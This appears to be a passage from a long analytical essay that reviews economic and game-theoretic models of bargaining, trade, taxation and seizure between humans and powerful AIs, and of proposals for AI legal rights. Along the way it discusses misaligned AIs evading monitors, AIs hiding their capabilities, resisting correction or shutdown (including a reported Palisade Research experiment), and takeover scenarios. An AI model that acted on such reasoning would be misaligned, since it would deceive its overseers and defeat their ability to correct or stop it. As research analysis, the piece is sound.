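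When there are many AIs, it also matters which ones spread. Suppose that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant keeps 75% and leaves people the rest. A misaligned variant keeps everything unless monitors catch it, in which case it loses 40%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, those variants keep 80% on average and spread faster than aligned ones. If monitors catch 80% of them, misaligned variants keep 68% on average and die out if they start out rare. But when the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, misaligned variants take over once they exceed about 22% of the population.

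Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a minority of aligned systems would use their power on people's behalf looks weaker in this setting. Each AI that cares about people would prefer that another AI support them. In equilibrium, the AIs that care most do the giving and so grow more slowly than the rest. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources falls short of the alignment that a lone, fully independent AI would need, the human share eventually falls to the baseline level or below. The result assumes that AIs that keep more resources grow faster. That assumption fails if developers reliably retire misaligned systems and customers reliably leave them, both of which Mohseni counts as sanctions.

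### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Humans who expect the AI to stop needing them might try to settle the terms while it still does. But a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Political scientists call this the commitment problem and have studied it as a cause of war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the condition under which such a shift leads to fighting. In a simple case, two states divide 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning today, so war is worth 56 a year to it and 24 to its rival. Both would do better with a split of 65 to 35. But next year the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 30%. The rival will then be able to get 56 by fighting and will accept no less, which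 leaves the declining state with 44. Unless the declining state hardly cares about the future, even getting the whole 100 this year would not make up for getting 44 instead of 56 in every later year, so it attacks now.

If the declining side's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, it could expect to keep 60 next year and would have no reason to attack. In this example, the shift causes a war only if it exceeds 25 percentage points. More generally, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than what peace saves.

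Neither side has to be mistaken about the other's strength or motives. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear a later attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this motive made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

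In Mohseni's version, humans are the declining side, and they can halt the development of more capable AI instead of going to war. They do so if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one. The halt can leave both sides worse off than a credible promise would have. Mohseni computed an example for a range of possible later levels of independence and bargaining power. With no alignment, humans imposed a wasteful halt in 65% of cases. At an alignment of 0.8, the share rose to 86%, because the AI's care had improved the first agreement and given people more to lose. The share fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Moderately good alignment might therefore make people more reluctant to develop more capable AI.

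A device that bound the AI to future terms would solve the problem, but it would have to hold against an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it. The terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they agreed. Both are reasons to make such commitments early.

People also need to know when to halt an AI, and the AI may withhold what they need to know. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI that values continuing has a reason to hide its ability, as long as hiding takes little effort and is likely to succeed. Aligned and misaligned AIs share this reason, so catching an AI hiding its ability would reveal nothing about its alignment. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

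### War between humans and AI

Mohseni's humans either reach an agreement or stop the project. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers war between humans and AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Because war destroys resources, some peaceful way of dividing them should always be better for both sides, but Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would be unusually bad at finding such a division and sticking to it.

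Humans and AIs might fail to reach a peaceful deal partly because they would probably disagree about who would win a war. AIs' test scores can't be converted into odds of military victory, there has been no similar war to learn from, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile tools. If the two sides are dividing a total of 100, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the total, then each expects to get 56 by fighting. No peaceful division can give both sides that much.

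Goldstein also expects large and sudden shifts in power, because AIs improve with more data and computing, some of their abilities appear abruptly, and they increasingly help to build better AIs. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves the declining side little time to build strength or find allies. The most likely subjects of negotiation would shift power further, since an AI becomes stronger in every later negotiation if it wins the right to improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve shifts power somewhat.

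Later work by Fearon, which Powell describes, suggests that a compromise might be possible. In Fearon's model, two states never fight if each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The side making the demands asks each time for as much as it can without making the other prefer to fight. A smooth rise in AI power could therefore be peaceful, but people would still give up their position a little at a time, and they would not do better by resisting at any step.

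Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each has civilians to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centers may be inside our cities. On Mohseni's account, because humans would lose a lot in a war, they get a worse bargain even if war never starts.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and increasing trade between humans and AIs so that both have more to lose. These proposals are for a middle stage, before AIs are dramatically stronger than humans. Goldstein excludes the later stage because people who step on anthills don't bargain with ants. The harm that the weaker side can do becomes too small to matter. This also happens in Mohseni's model as capability grows.

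Mohseni advises people to preserve their ability to harm an AI's interests, since it will be their only leverage once the AI stops needing them. But Goldstein points out that a rising power may strike first if it expects a preventive attack. So the ability that gets people a better share also gives a rising AI a motive to disarm them. Leverage that people can use only in response to a breach, such as an agreed penalty, would probably be safer than leverage they could also use to strike first.

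### People may become cheap to keep

One objection to Mohseni's pessimism is that AI could make the economy so large that looking after humans would take only a tiny share of its resources. In the model, this means people can produce more with the same resources. If s, which measures this productivity, rises from 4 to 100, people need only 1% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

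The main result still holds. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them still loses something by leaving them 1%, so it won't. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of a billionaire who won't give away $77.

The condition is much easier to meet, however, when people need only a small share of the AI's output. If they need 1%, exchange can work until independence reaches 0.99. At full independence, they need to be able to reduce the AI's output by only a little over 1%, rather than a quarter, so the ability to cause minor disruption could be enough. The outcome then depends on whether the share they need shrinks faster than the share they can disrupt. If people can destroy 30 units and the AI's capability grows to 10,000, their leverage falls to 0.3%, which is again too small if they still need 1%.

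The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect is easier to challenge. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 4 to 40. People then need 2.5% of the resources, so the AI gives up 2.5 units, as before, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.80 instead of climbing to 0.975. Mohseni accepts that if human productivity keeps pace with AI capability, the requirement never approaches 1. The reply is that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is plausible for the very long run, but it gives little reason to think alignment must be nearly perfect in the first few decades, when AI capability and s could both be rising quickly.

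### An AI that needs nothing may leave people alone

Mohseni attributes another objection to the writer Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. People with little power are easy to push aside but seldom in the way. If the AI can get what it wants without affecting anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. Their disagreement point then equals their baseline, as it does for Restrepo's workers who move to a zone without AGI.

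Mohseni agrees with this, which removes the results that matter most to anyone who mainly wants to know whether people will be all right. Mutualism still ends, because the AI gains nothing from people and has no reason to pay them. But it no longer follows that people end up worse off than before AI. Undercutting also becomes harmless, because competition can't push suppliers below a fallback that is as good as their baseline.

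The objection holds only if the AIs don't want what people have. A single group of AIs with a use for land could leave people worse off just by outbidding them for it.

Even if AI left people alone, they might have less than they had before AI, when nobody could overrule them. Mohseni extends the model to people who value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, as well as consumption. Even an AI whose goal can be fully satisfied with limited resources has a reason to resist correction, because correction might change that goal. How aligned the AI needs to be depends on how often people would use their control to correct it and on how much they value control. If full control would lead to a correction half the time, and control makes up a quarter of the human payoff, an AI that has achieved its goal and holds all the bargaining power needs an alignment of at least 0.67. This assumes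 that no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control. The figure doesn't rise with capability, but it rises as oversight gets more effective, because an AI has more reason to resist overseers who actually correct it. Barnett's argument may therefore hold for people's comfort but not for their power.

### AIs may have goals that they can satisfy

Both objections concern the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni tested how much the results depend on this premise by rerunning the model so that the value of the AI's goal no longer grew with capability. In the cases least favorable to people, where independence, the AI's bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to people were all high, the median alignment required fell from 0.984 to 0.511, and no case still required near-perfect alignment. The condition for exchange didn't change, because it doesn't depend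 on capability.

That second run still assumes that the AI can always use more resources. If a tenth of them were enough for the AI and it had no use for the rest, it would lose nothing by leaving the rest to people. Mohseni's formula for goals with diminishing returns implies that the AI would then share even if it cared almost nothing about people. The claim that an independent AI gives people nothing would also fail, because it assumes that the AI loses something with every unit it gives up.

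*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs whose wants can be fully satisfied are unlikely. An AI trained in the current way would probably have many preferences, and a single insatiable one would make the whole set insatiable. The AI might get nearly everything it wanted from the output of one nuclear power plant and still have some use for all the others. Similarly, people's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but many people would keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do so.

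The logic is sound, but it only shows that the AI would have some use for more resources, however slight. In Mohseni's model, the AI's choice depends on how much it values those resources compared with what it would give up to get them. If it values them only slightly, a modest amount of care for others or a small risk of damage in a fight could be enough to deter it. An AI that cared about nobody and could safely take everything would do so even if it valued the extra resources only slightly.

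Developers may be able to make AIs more likely to accept a deal than to rebel. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, the research group Redwood Research recommends giving AIs some of the things they turn out to want, if these are cheap and the AIs haven't behaved dangerously, because refusing would needlessly turn an AI that might have cooperated into an adversary. Forethought, another research group, proposes AIs for which each additional unit of resources matters less than the last. Such an AI would be cautious about gambles. Suppose it values resources by their square root and can choose between a guaranteed 30 units and a rebellion with an even chance of winning 100 units or nothing. The guaranteed units are worth about 5.5 to it and the rebellion 5, so it takes the guaranteed units. An AI that valued every unit equally would rebel, because rebellion would win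 it 50 units on average.

If the chance of success rises to 99%, the rebellion is worth 9.9 even to the cautious AI, and buying it off would take a payment of about 98 units. Both groups acknowledge this limit and intend their proposals for AIs that might fail if they tried to take over. Redwood Research warns that AIs whose wishes are easy to satisfy would still be at high risk of seizing control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

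## Models of trade against seizure

An AI strong enough to take everything people own might still choose not to while they make something it wants. It can take only what already exists, and people who expect to lose whatever they produce will produce less. Several recent models therefore compare one large seizure with a long series of smaller gains from trade. Their conclusions are more hopeful than those of Mohseni's model, mainly because they assume the AI keeps wanting what people can offer.

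### A paperclip maker that needs zinc

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligent AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or take it. Thompson works out which it would choose as people's position gets weaker.

At first, governments can punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity or keeping a bond it has posted for good behavior. The AI would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished, but the threat works only if people would carry it out. If people lose 30 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If they would lose 40 by punishing it, they let the theft go, and the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might put up with minor thefts, just as societies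 put up with some crime. But an AI that knew this could keep every theft slightly too small to be worth punishing and steal as often as it liked. To stop it, people would need a policy of punishing small thefts at a loss.

Suppose now that no government can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that would take less from them. To keep them, the local AI can only skim, which means taking little enough that they prefer to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The AI never buys zinc at this stage, because skimming always brings it more, so competition between AIs lowers the rate of theft but doesn't get people paid. It also protects only what people can take with them, which excludes assets such as mines.

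### When taxing beats taking everything

If the rivals collude, or one AI overpowers the rest, people cannot leave one AI for another. Thompson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argues that the AI might still not take everything. A ruler who expects to collect from the same people every year has an encompassing interest in them, meaning a stake in their total output, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. The AI may therefore tax people but leave them enough that it is worth continuing to produce.

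For example, taking everything might bring the AI 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, because people no longer make much. Taxing brings 40 every year. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, which is the value it puts today on receiving one unit a year from now. If that factor is d, then:

value of taxing = 40 ÷ (1 − d)

value of seizing = 100 + 10d ÷ (1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that taxing is worth at least as much when 40 ≥ 100 − 90d, which means when d is at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, each option is worth 120. Thompson's general condition is:

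discount factor ≥ (seizure this year − tax) ÷ (seizure this year − seizure in later years)

An agent with a discount factor of two thirds is not very patient. As a lender, it would ask for 50% interest a year. Thompson expects a digital AI to be far more patient, because it can back itself up and so has no natural lifespan. But the AI can collect future taxes only if it stays in control of the people it taxes. If it doesn't mind waiting but has a 40% chance each year of losing them to a rival, it should value next year's tax at only 60% of this year's. That is below two thirds, so it will take everything now. Among many competing agents, the risk of losing control could matter more than how long each agent lasts.

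Thompson also warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term. Some safety researchers favor this design because it would give AIs less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. But if such an AI came to rule people anyway, it would be more likely to take everything they had.

Thompson calls taxation in this model a kind of theft, because people get nothing in return, and it never ends. Slavery fits the model just as well, because a slave owner also has a stake in future output. Thompson therefore reasons that a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these increased what it could extract, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty.

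That reasoning applies only to people who produce more than it takes to support them. The model treats humanity as a single producer, so it leaves out people who are too old or ill to work. An AI that kept workers healthy out of self-interest would have no such reason to look after their retired parents, unless the workers produced more when their parents were safe.

Thompson suggests that the AI might even limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes accepted fixed taxes or legal procedures so that their subjects would invest more, and the AI might do the same to get more zinc. At this stage, though, nobody could hold the AI to such limits, so they would last only as long as they benefited the AI.

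### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same territory, so it has no stake in what people produce later. The AI would take any surplus, so people produce only what they need to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson takes this idea, known as trading on credit, from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

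Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI once the zinc arrives. The AI could instead make 40 by ignoring people and working on something else, or only 5 by robbing them, because they own almost nothing. It will pay for the zinc in advance if its discount factor for the time until delivery is at least 40/50, or 0.8. If it is less patient, it ignores people, and they remain at subsistence.

Nobody has to organize this strike, because anyone who produced a surplus would lose it. When the AI pays in advance, the strike gets people the same payoff as when a government protected them, although Thompson describes each case as worse for people than the one before. People do better than under the tax because they can refuse to produce, which the taxation model doesn't allow.

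The result depends on the game ending once people deliver. If they take the payment and don't deliver, the AI can come back and seize what they have, so it could presumably also come back for the payment after they deliver. People could reduce this risk by asking for something the AI can't take back, such as the formula for a vaccine. A harder problem is that an AI strong enough to take people's zinc may also be strong enough to force them to mine it.

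Withholding also protects only things that don't exist yet, so it would help workers more than rentiers, whose land, buildings and machines an AI could take at once.

### An AI that could mine its own zinc

Taxation is attractive in the earlier example because the AI gets only 10 a year after a seizure. This assumes that only people produce zinc and that they produce little once the AI has robbed them. If the AI could run the mines with machines, seizure would bring in more in later years. The table keeps the first year's seizure at 100 and the tax at 40, and changes only what the AI gets in the years after a seizure.

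| Yearly income after a seizure | Discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 or more |
| 20 | 0.75 or more |
| 30 | 0.86 or more |
| 38 | 0.97 or more |
| 40 or more | None |

Even a patient AI will take everything if it can do at least as well without people, which in this example means making 40 a year without their cooperation. The AI's independence has the same effect in Mohseni's model. Such an AI is an exception to Thompson's conclusion that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

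An AI's patience can even work against people. Suppose the AI could spend 200 on machines that would replace the people it taxes and raise its yearly income from 40 to 60, starting next year. The extra income is worth 180 today to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, which is less than the machines cost, so it goes on taxing people. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.95, values the extra income at 380 and replaces them.

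Like Smith, Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI would still want human output, because its computing power would be worth more in other uses. But people also use land, energy and materials, and they keep 60% of what they produce after a 40% tax. The AI would prefer the tax only if it expected to get less from putting all of that into machines.

As Barnett also argues, an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob them. But it might still harm them, for instance by polluting, and Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since an AI that had no use for anything people owned would have no use for their payment. If it did want something of theirs, it would again have to choose between trading for it and taking it.

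### Humans and AIs under current law

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an earlier period, when AIs are roughly as capable as people and either side might win a fight. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who argued that humans and AIs would find it unusually hard to avoid war. They ask whether changing the law could make peace the better choice for both sides.

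Under current law, an AI system has no rights or duties. It belongs to whoever made it, and its owner may copy, change or delete it. A company that finds its system's goals overlap with its own by 40% will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that can plan ahead would expect this and have a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once the company has deleted or retrained it. If it did resist, the police and the courts would side with the company.

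Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the following payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI, which companies would see as routine maintenance.

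The model depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If an AI would rather leave peaceful humans alone than attack them, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that expects its owner to delete it has little to lose. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. In one example, the owner can't delete the AI but can still make it work, which gives the owner 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and the owner would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

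That solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of it works, because the owner would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey and would then do better by leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last, since everything it gains comes at its owner's expense.

Trade doesn't have this problem, because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that capable AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A court could enforce a contract under which people supply computing power and an AI designs a vaccine, but not a contract against attacking each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from setting the price by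 threatening damage.

### How much trade keeps the peace

In the model, each contract earns each side 3, and they can make another one in the next round. An attack ends the game, and a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, so peace is then the best outcome for both.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more rounds, but it could also mean that no number of rounds is enough. With a constant discount factor d per round, an endless series of 3s is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, the discount factor for a whole year only has to be above about 0.80, which is not hard to meet. If a round lasts a year, the AI would have to discount the future by less than 0.06% a year. So peace depends on how much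 trade is worth each year compared with what an attacker could seize.

The number 1,667 also depends on the model's assumption that an attacker loses everything it has earned by trading. After 1,666 rounds, each side has 4,998. An AI that then attacked would finish with 5,000, a gain of only 2. If it could keep its earlier earnings, it would finish with 9,998, and past trade would give people no protection. The AI would compare the 5,000 from attacking with what it could still earn by trading, so deterring an attack would always require at least 1,667 more rounds ahead, even without discounting.

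So it matters whether the trade has a foreseeable end. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Filan raised a version of the commitment problem in which each side may want to strike first if both expect AIs to become strong enough to take everything one day. Salib agreed that a predictable war in the near future would lead to war now, though a date millions of years away might not matter. The argument works only if both sides believe that worthwhile trade could continue indefinitely.

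Filan asked whether it would then be better not to find out how long human work will stay valuable. Salib concluded that it is probably better to know, because people could use the knowledge to shape what happens. It would also be unwise to rely on a capable AI not working out the answer.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack is a stable outcome alongside peace, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. As trade becomes more valuable, each side can tolerate a higher risk of attack and still do better by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side and the other payoffs are unchanged, an AI should trade if it thinks the chance that humans will attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five sixths.

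Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade. This would be hard to fake, because people would give up some of the value of the AIs' work. But Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would unite to override the rights if some AIs attempted a takeover. A peaceful AI might then lose its rights because of what other AIs had done, so it has reason to doubt those rights from the start.

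The model also assumes that the two sides share the gains from trade equally. If the AI took 5 of the 6 units gained from each contract, its total gains would pass 5,000 after 1,001 rounds, but people's would take 5,001 rounds. Because people would gain more slowly, the AI has a reason to offer them more while they can still mount a dangerous attack. Once they can't, the AI can keep nearly all the gains without risking one.

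Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade would reduce conflict while humans and AIs each had something the other wanted. They provide little evidence about whether it would do so if one side could replace everything the other produces.

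### AIs too strong for the bargain

The proposal is meant for AIs that could lose a fight with humans and gain from trade with them. Salib and Goldstein concede that the most capable AIs may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. If the first AIs considered for rights are already that strong, they write, humans will die whether or not they grant those rights.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it gained more from seizure than from trade. It would need cheap weapons that left everything it wanted intact and worked too fast for people to destroy those things first. It would also need to have no valuable use for human labor. But human labor could lose its value to the AI much sooner if energy limits the AI's work, an exception Smith also makes. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, after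 which chips would be the scarce resource. That would help people only while chips remained scarcer than energy.

Salib told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting much military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something and the trade can go on for years. The example shows that a much stronger party may prefer to trade. The comparison is weaker if the stronger party could clear the land and grow the coffee itself with machines that cost less than the farmers.

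Rights could also help AIs become too strong for the bargain to hold. An AI with money could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or spend money on weapons or influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy.

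If AIs owned property, these duties would be easier to enforce, because an AI that broke them would have something to lose. Ordinary damages would be too low, though, since an AI that secretly improved itself might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape control.

They also suggest a system that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This could harm AIs a great deal and people much less, because people do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. People would have this leverage until AIs had enough chips or could make them somewhere people couldn't reach.

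### Courts, copies and companies

Filan doubted that contract rights would add much, because lawsuits often cost more than the sum in dispute and people mostly keep small bargains because they care about their reputations. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said it works best in close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Large-scale trade between strangers also needs courts. Without property rights, an AI's owner could still empty its account, even if the AI had an excellent reputation.

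A more serious difficulty is that courts need someone to carry out their orders. As long as people control the police and the power supply, a court can make either side keep a contract. If AIs become strong enough to ignore the court, it can hold only people to their promises. The proposal in *Against Coercion* relies instead on AIs wanting a legal order that protects them from one another.

Courts would also need to know which AI had made a promise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions.

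Punishing the wrong agent would deter nobody. Arbel and colleagues compare this to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behavior. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, they can divide the punishment and the profits however they like, and the law should treat them as one agent. Courts would therefore have to know whether an AI's copies share its goals.

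Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with attempts to shut them down. Models that already did so resisted more when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. This suggests that at least some models behave as if the survival of a copy matters.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question of what counts as one AI by giving legal rights to a new kind of company, which they call an A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate identifying it. A court could then fine the company without deciding how many AIs were inside it.

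They expect the AIs running a company to share control only with others that have the same goals, because anyone else might misuse the company's money and computing power. Companies that shared control with those who had different goals would tend to fail, so over time each surviving company should come to behave like a single agent with consistent goals. Legal penalties could then influence how these companies behave.

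Human ownership of AI-run companies makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but it could weaken the AIs' incentive to keep the peace. If the owners could empty a company's accounts whenever they liked, its AI managers would have little more to lose than an AI has under current law. Taking that power away would leave the owners with less control over the property than ownership normally gives.

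These proposals would require new laws. As Salib and Goldstein describe the law in 2026, AIs are not legal persons, and contracts with them are unenforceable at best. Corporations show that a nonhuman entity can have the necessary rights, but humans still have to direct them. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they caused, but this did not become law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI addresses the risk that a model will escape human control, but it places the duties on the model's developer. If a model did escape, it would have no property for a court to take.

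## Property rights as a convention among the strong

In the models so far, people keep something because they are useful or can do damage. The philosopher David Hume considers creatures with neither advantage in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines a species living among us that can reason but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us regret mistreating it. He thinks we would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could not own anything: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

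This follows from Hume's view of what property is for. Where something is plentiful, as air and water usually are, nobody needs rules about who owns it. The rules also lapse in a famine or a shipwreck, when following them would no longer keep people alive. Property rules are useful between these extremes, where goods are limited, people are mostly selfish and everyone gains from everyone else's restraint. That last condition fails when some creatures can't retaliate, because the strong gain nothing by showing restraint toward them.

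Humans could not rely much on this gentleness. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that humanity in Hume's sense is a sentiment that extends to every feeling creature but rarely leads people to act for anyone outside their own circle. People are not considered vicious for failing to help a distant stranger, and they can easily assume that someone closer will. Hume also writes that Europeans felt so superior to Native Americans that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

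But Hume's example has only two sides, and the strong act as one. In his next paragraph, Hume describes a case where they don't. Men have the strength to keep women from owning anything, and in many nations they did so, but Hume thinks women's charm usually lets them "break the confederacy" and share in men's rights. Whatever the reason, the weaker side's position then depends on whether the stronger side stays united.

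### Why the strong might protect everyone

Without law, the strongest coalition can take what it likes from everyone else, and a new coalition can then form and rob some of the winners. Law replaces these shifting alliances with a standing majority whose members commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack. A robber then has to face the majority, however weak the victim is. To succeed, the robber would have to persuade much of the majority to change sides at about the same time, and anyone who hears of the plan too early can report it.

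Members of the majority may not want to change sides even if they safely could. Suppose ten equally strong AI firms own 100 each and people own 200. If the firms seize the people's property and share it equally, each will have 120. But they will have established that a majority can take everything from a minority, and six of them could do the same to the other four. If each firm now has a one in six chance of losing all it has, it can expect to end up with 100, which is what it started with. At any higher risk, it would have done better to leave the people's property alone.

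| Each AI firm owns | People own | Each firm has after a seizure | Later risk of losing everything that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 120 | Above 17% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,020 | Above 2% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 300 | Above 67% |
| 0 | 200 | 20 | None |

AIs' fear of being expropriated next protects people best when AIs are already rich and people own comparatively little. At the start, people own nearly everything and AIs own nothing, so this fear protects people least. Until AIs become rich, people would need some other protection, such as being hard to replace.

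The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should care more about sharing a legal system with future machines than about sharing values with them. In his book *The Age of Em*, he imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that run far faster than the originals. In a passage quoted in Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson hopes that ordinary people would become the retirees of that world and live on what they owned when it began. He says workers today refrain from killing retirees and taking their savings partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because workers have social ties to retirees.

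Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has developed the argument furthest, in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody could trust that their property was safe afterward. People would then stop working and investing, and even those who kept their wealth would find less to buy with it.

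Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to. Drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road for this reason, even if they don't like one another. Unlike the peace that Salib and Goldstein propose, Assadi's solution doesn't depend on AIs wanting something people can sell, and it is meant to hold even when all humans live on income from property rather than work.

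Strong property rights don't depend on human instincts. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share the kill, and ridicule, shun and sometimes murder those who refuse. If people adopted strong property rights because large societies need them, rather than because they evolved to want them, AIs might keep them for the same reason.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' policy of "War Communism" as evidence of what happens when property rights fail. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and took crops from peasants. According to the interview, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia's civil war accounts for some of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks threatened nearly everyone's property, so the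 episode is good evidence that a complex economy needs property rights, but it doesn't show what happens when a majority robs one group and leaves everyone else alone.

Patel makes a similar case using taxes. An American with a six-figure income gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people. Few would give a stranger that much voluntarily. People pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well, though they might leave if the rate were 99%. Patel expects AIs to accept human laws as long as that is likewise easier than breaking them or leaving. An AI that left to build its own economy in the desert would fall behind AIs that stayed and leased factories and power from people. That disadvantage lasts only while people own things that AIs can't quickly build for themselves.

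### Who could be next

Taking humans' property will make AIs fear for their own only if the same could happen to them. Filan suggested that AIs might draw the line between those who do useful work and those who do none. A working AI would then have nothing to fear from a rule that takes property from idle humans.

Assadi replied that working AIs will become idle too. Newer models will eventually do everything the weakest type of AI can do at lower cost, leaving it with savings and no work, as people will be. An AI that foresees this has the same reason to protect the idle that a worker who plans to retire has.

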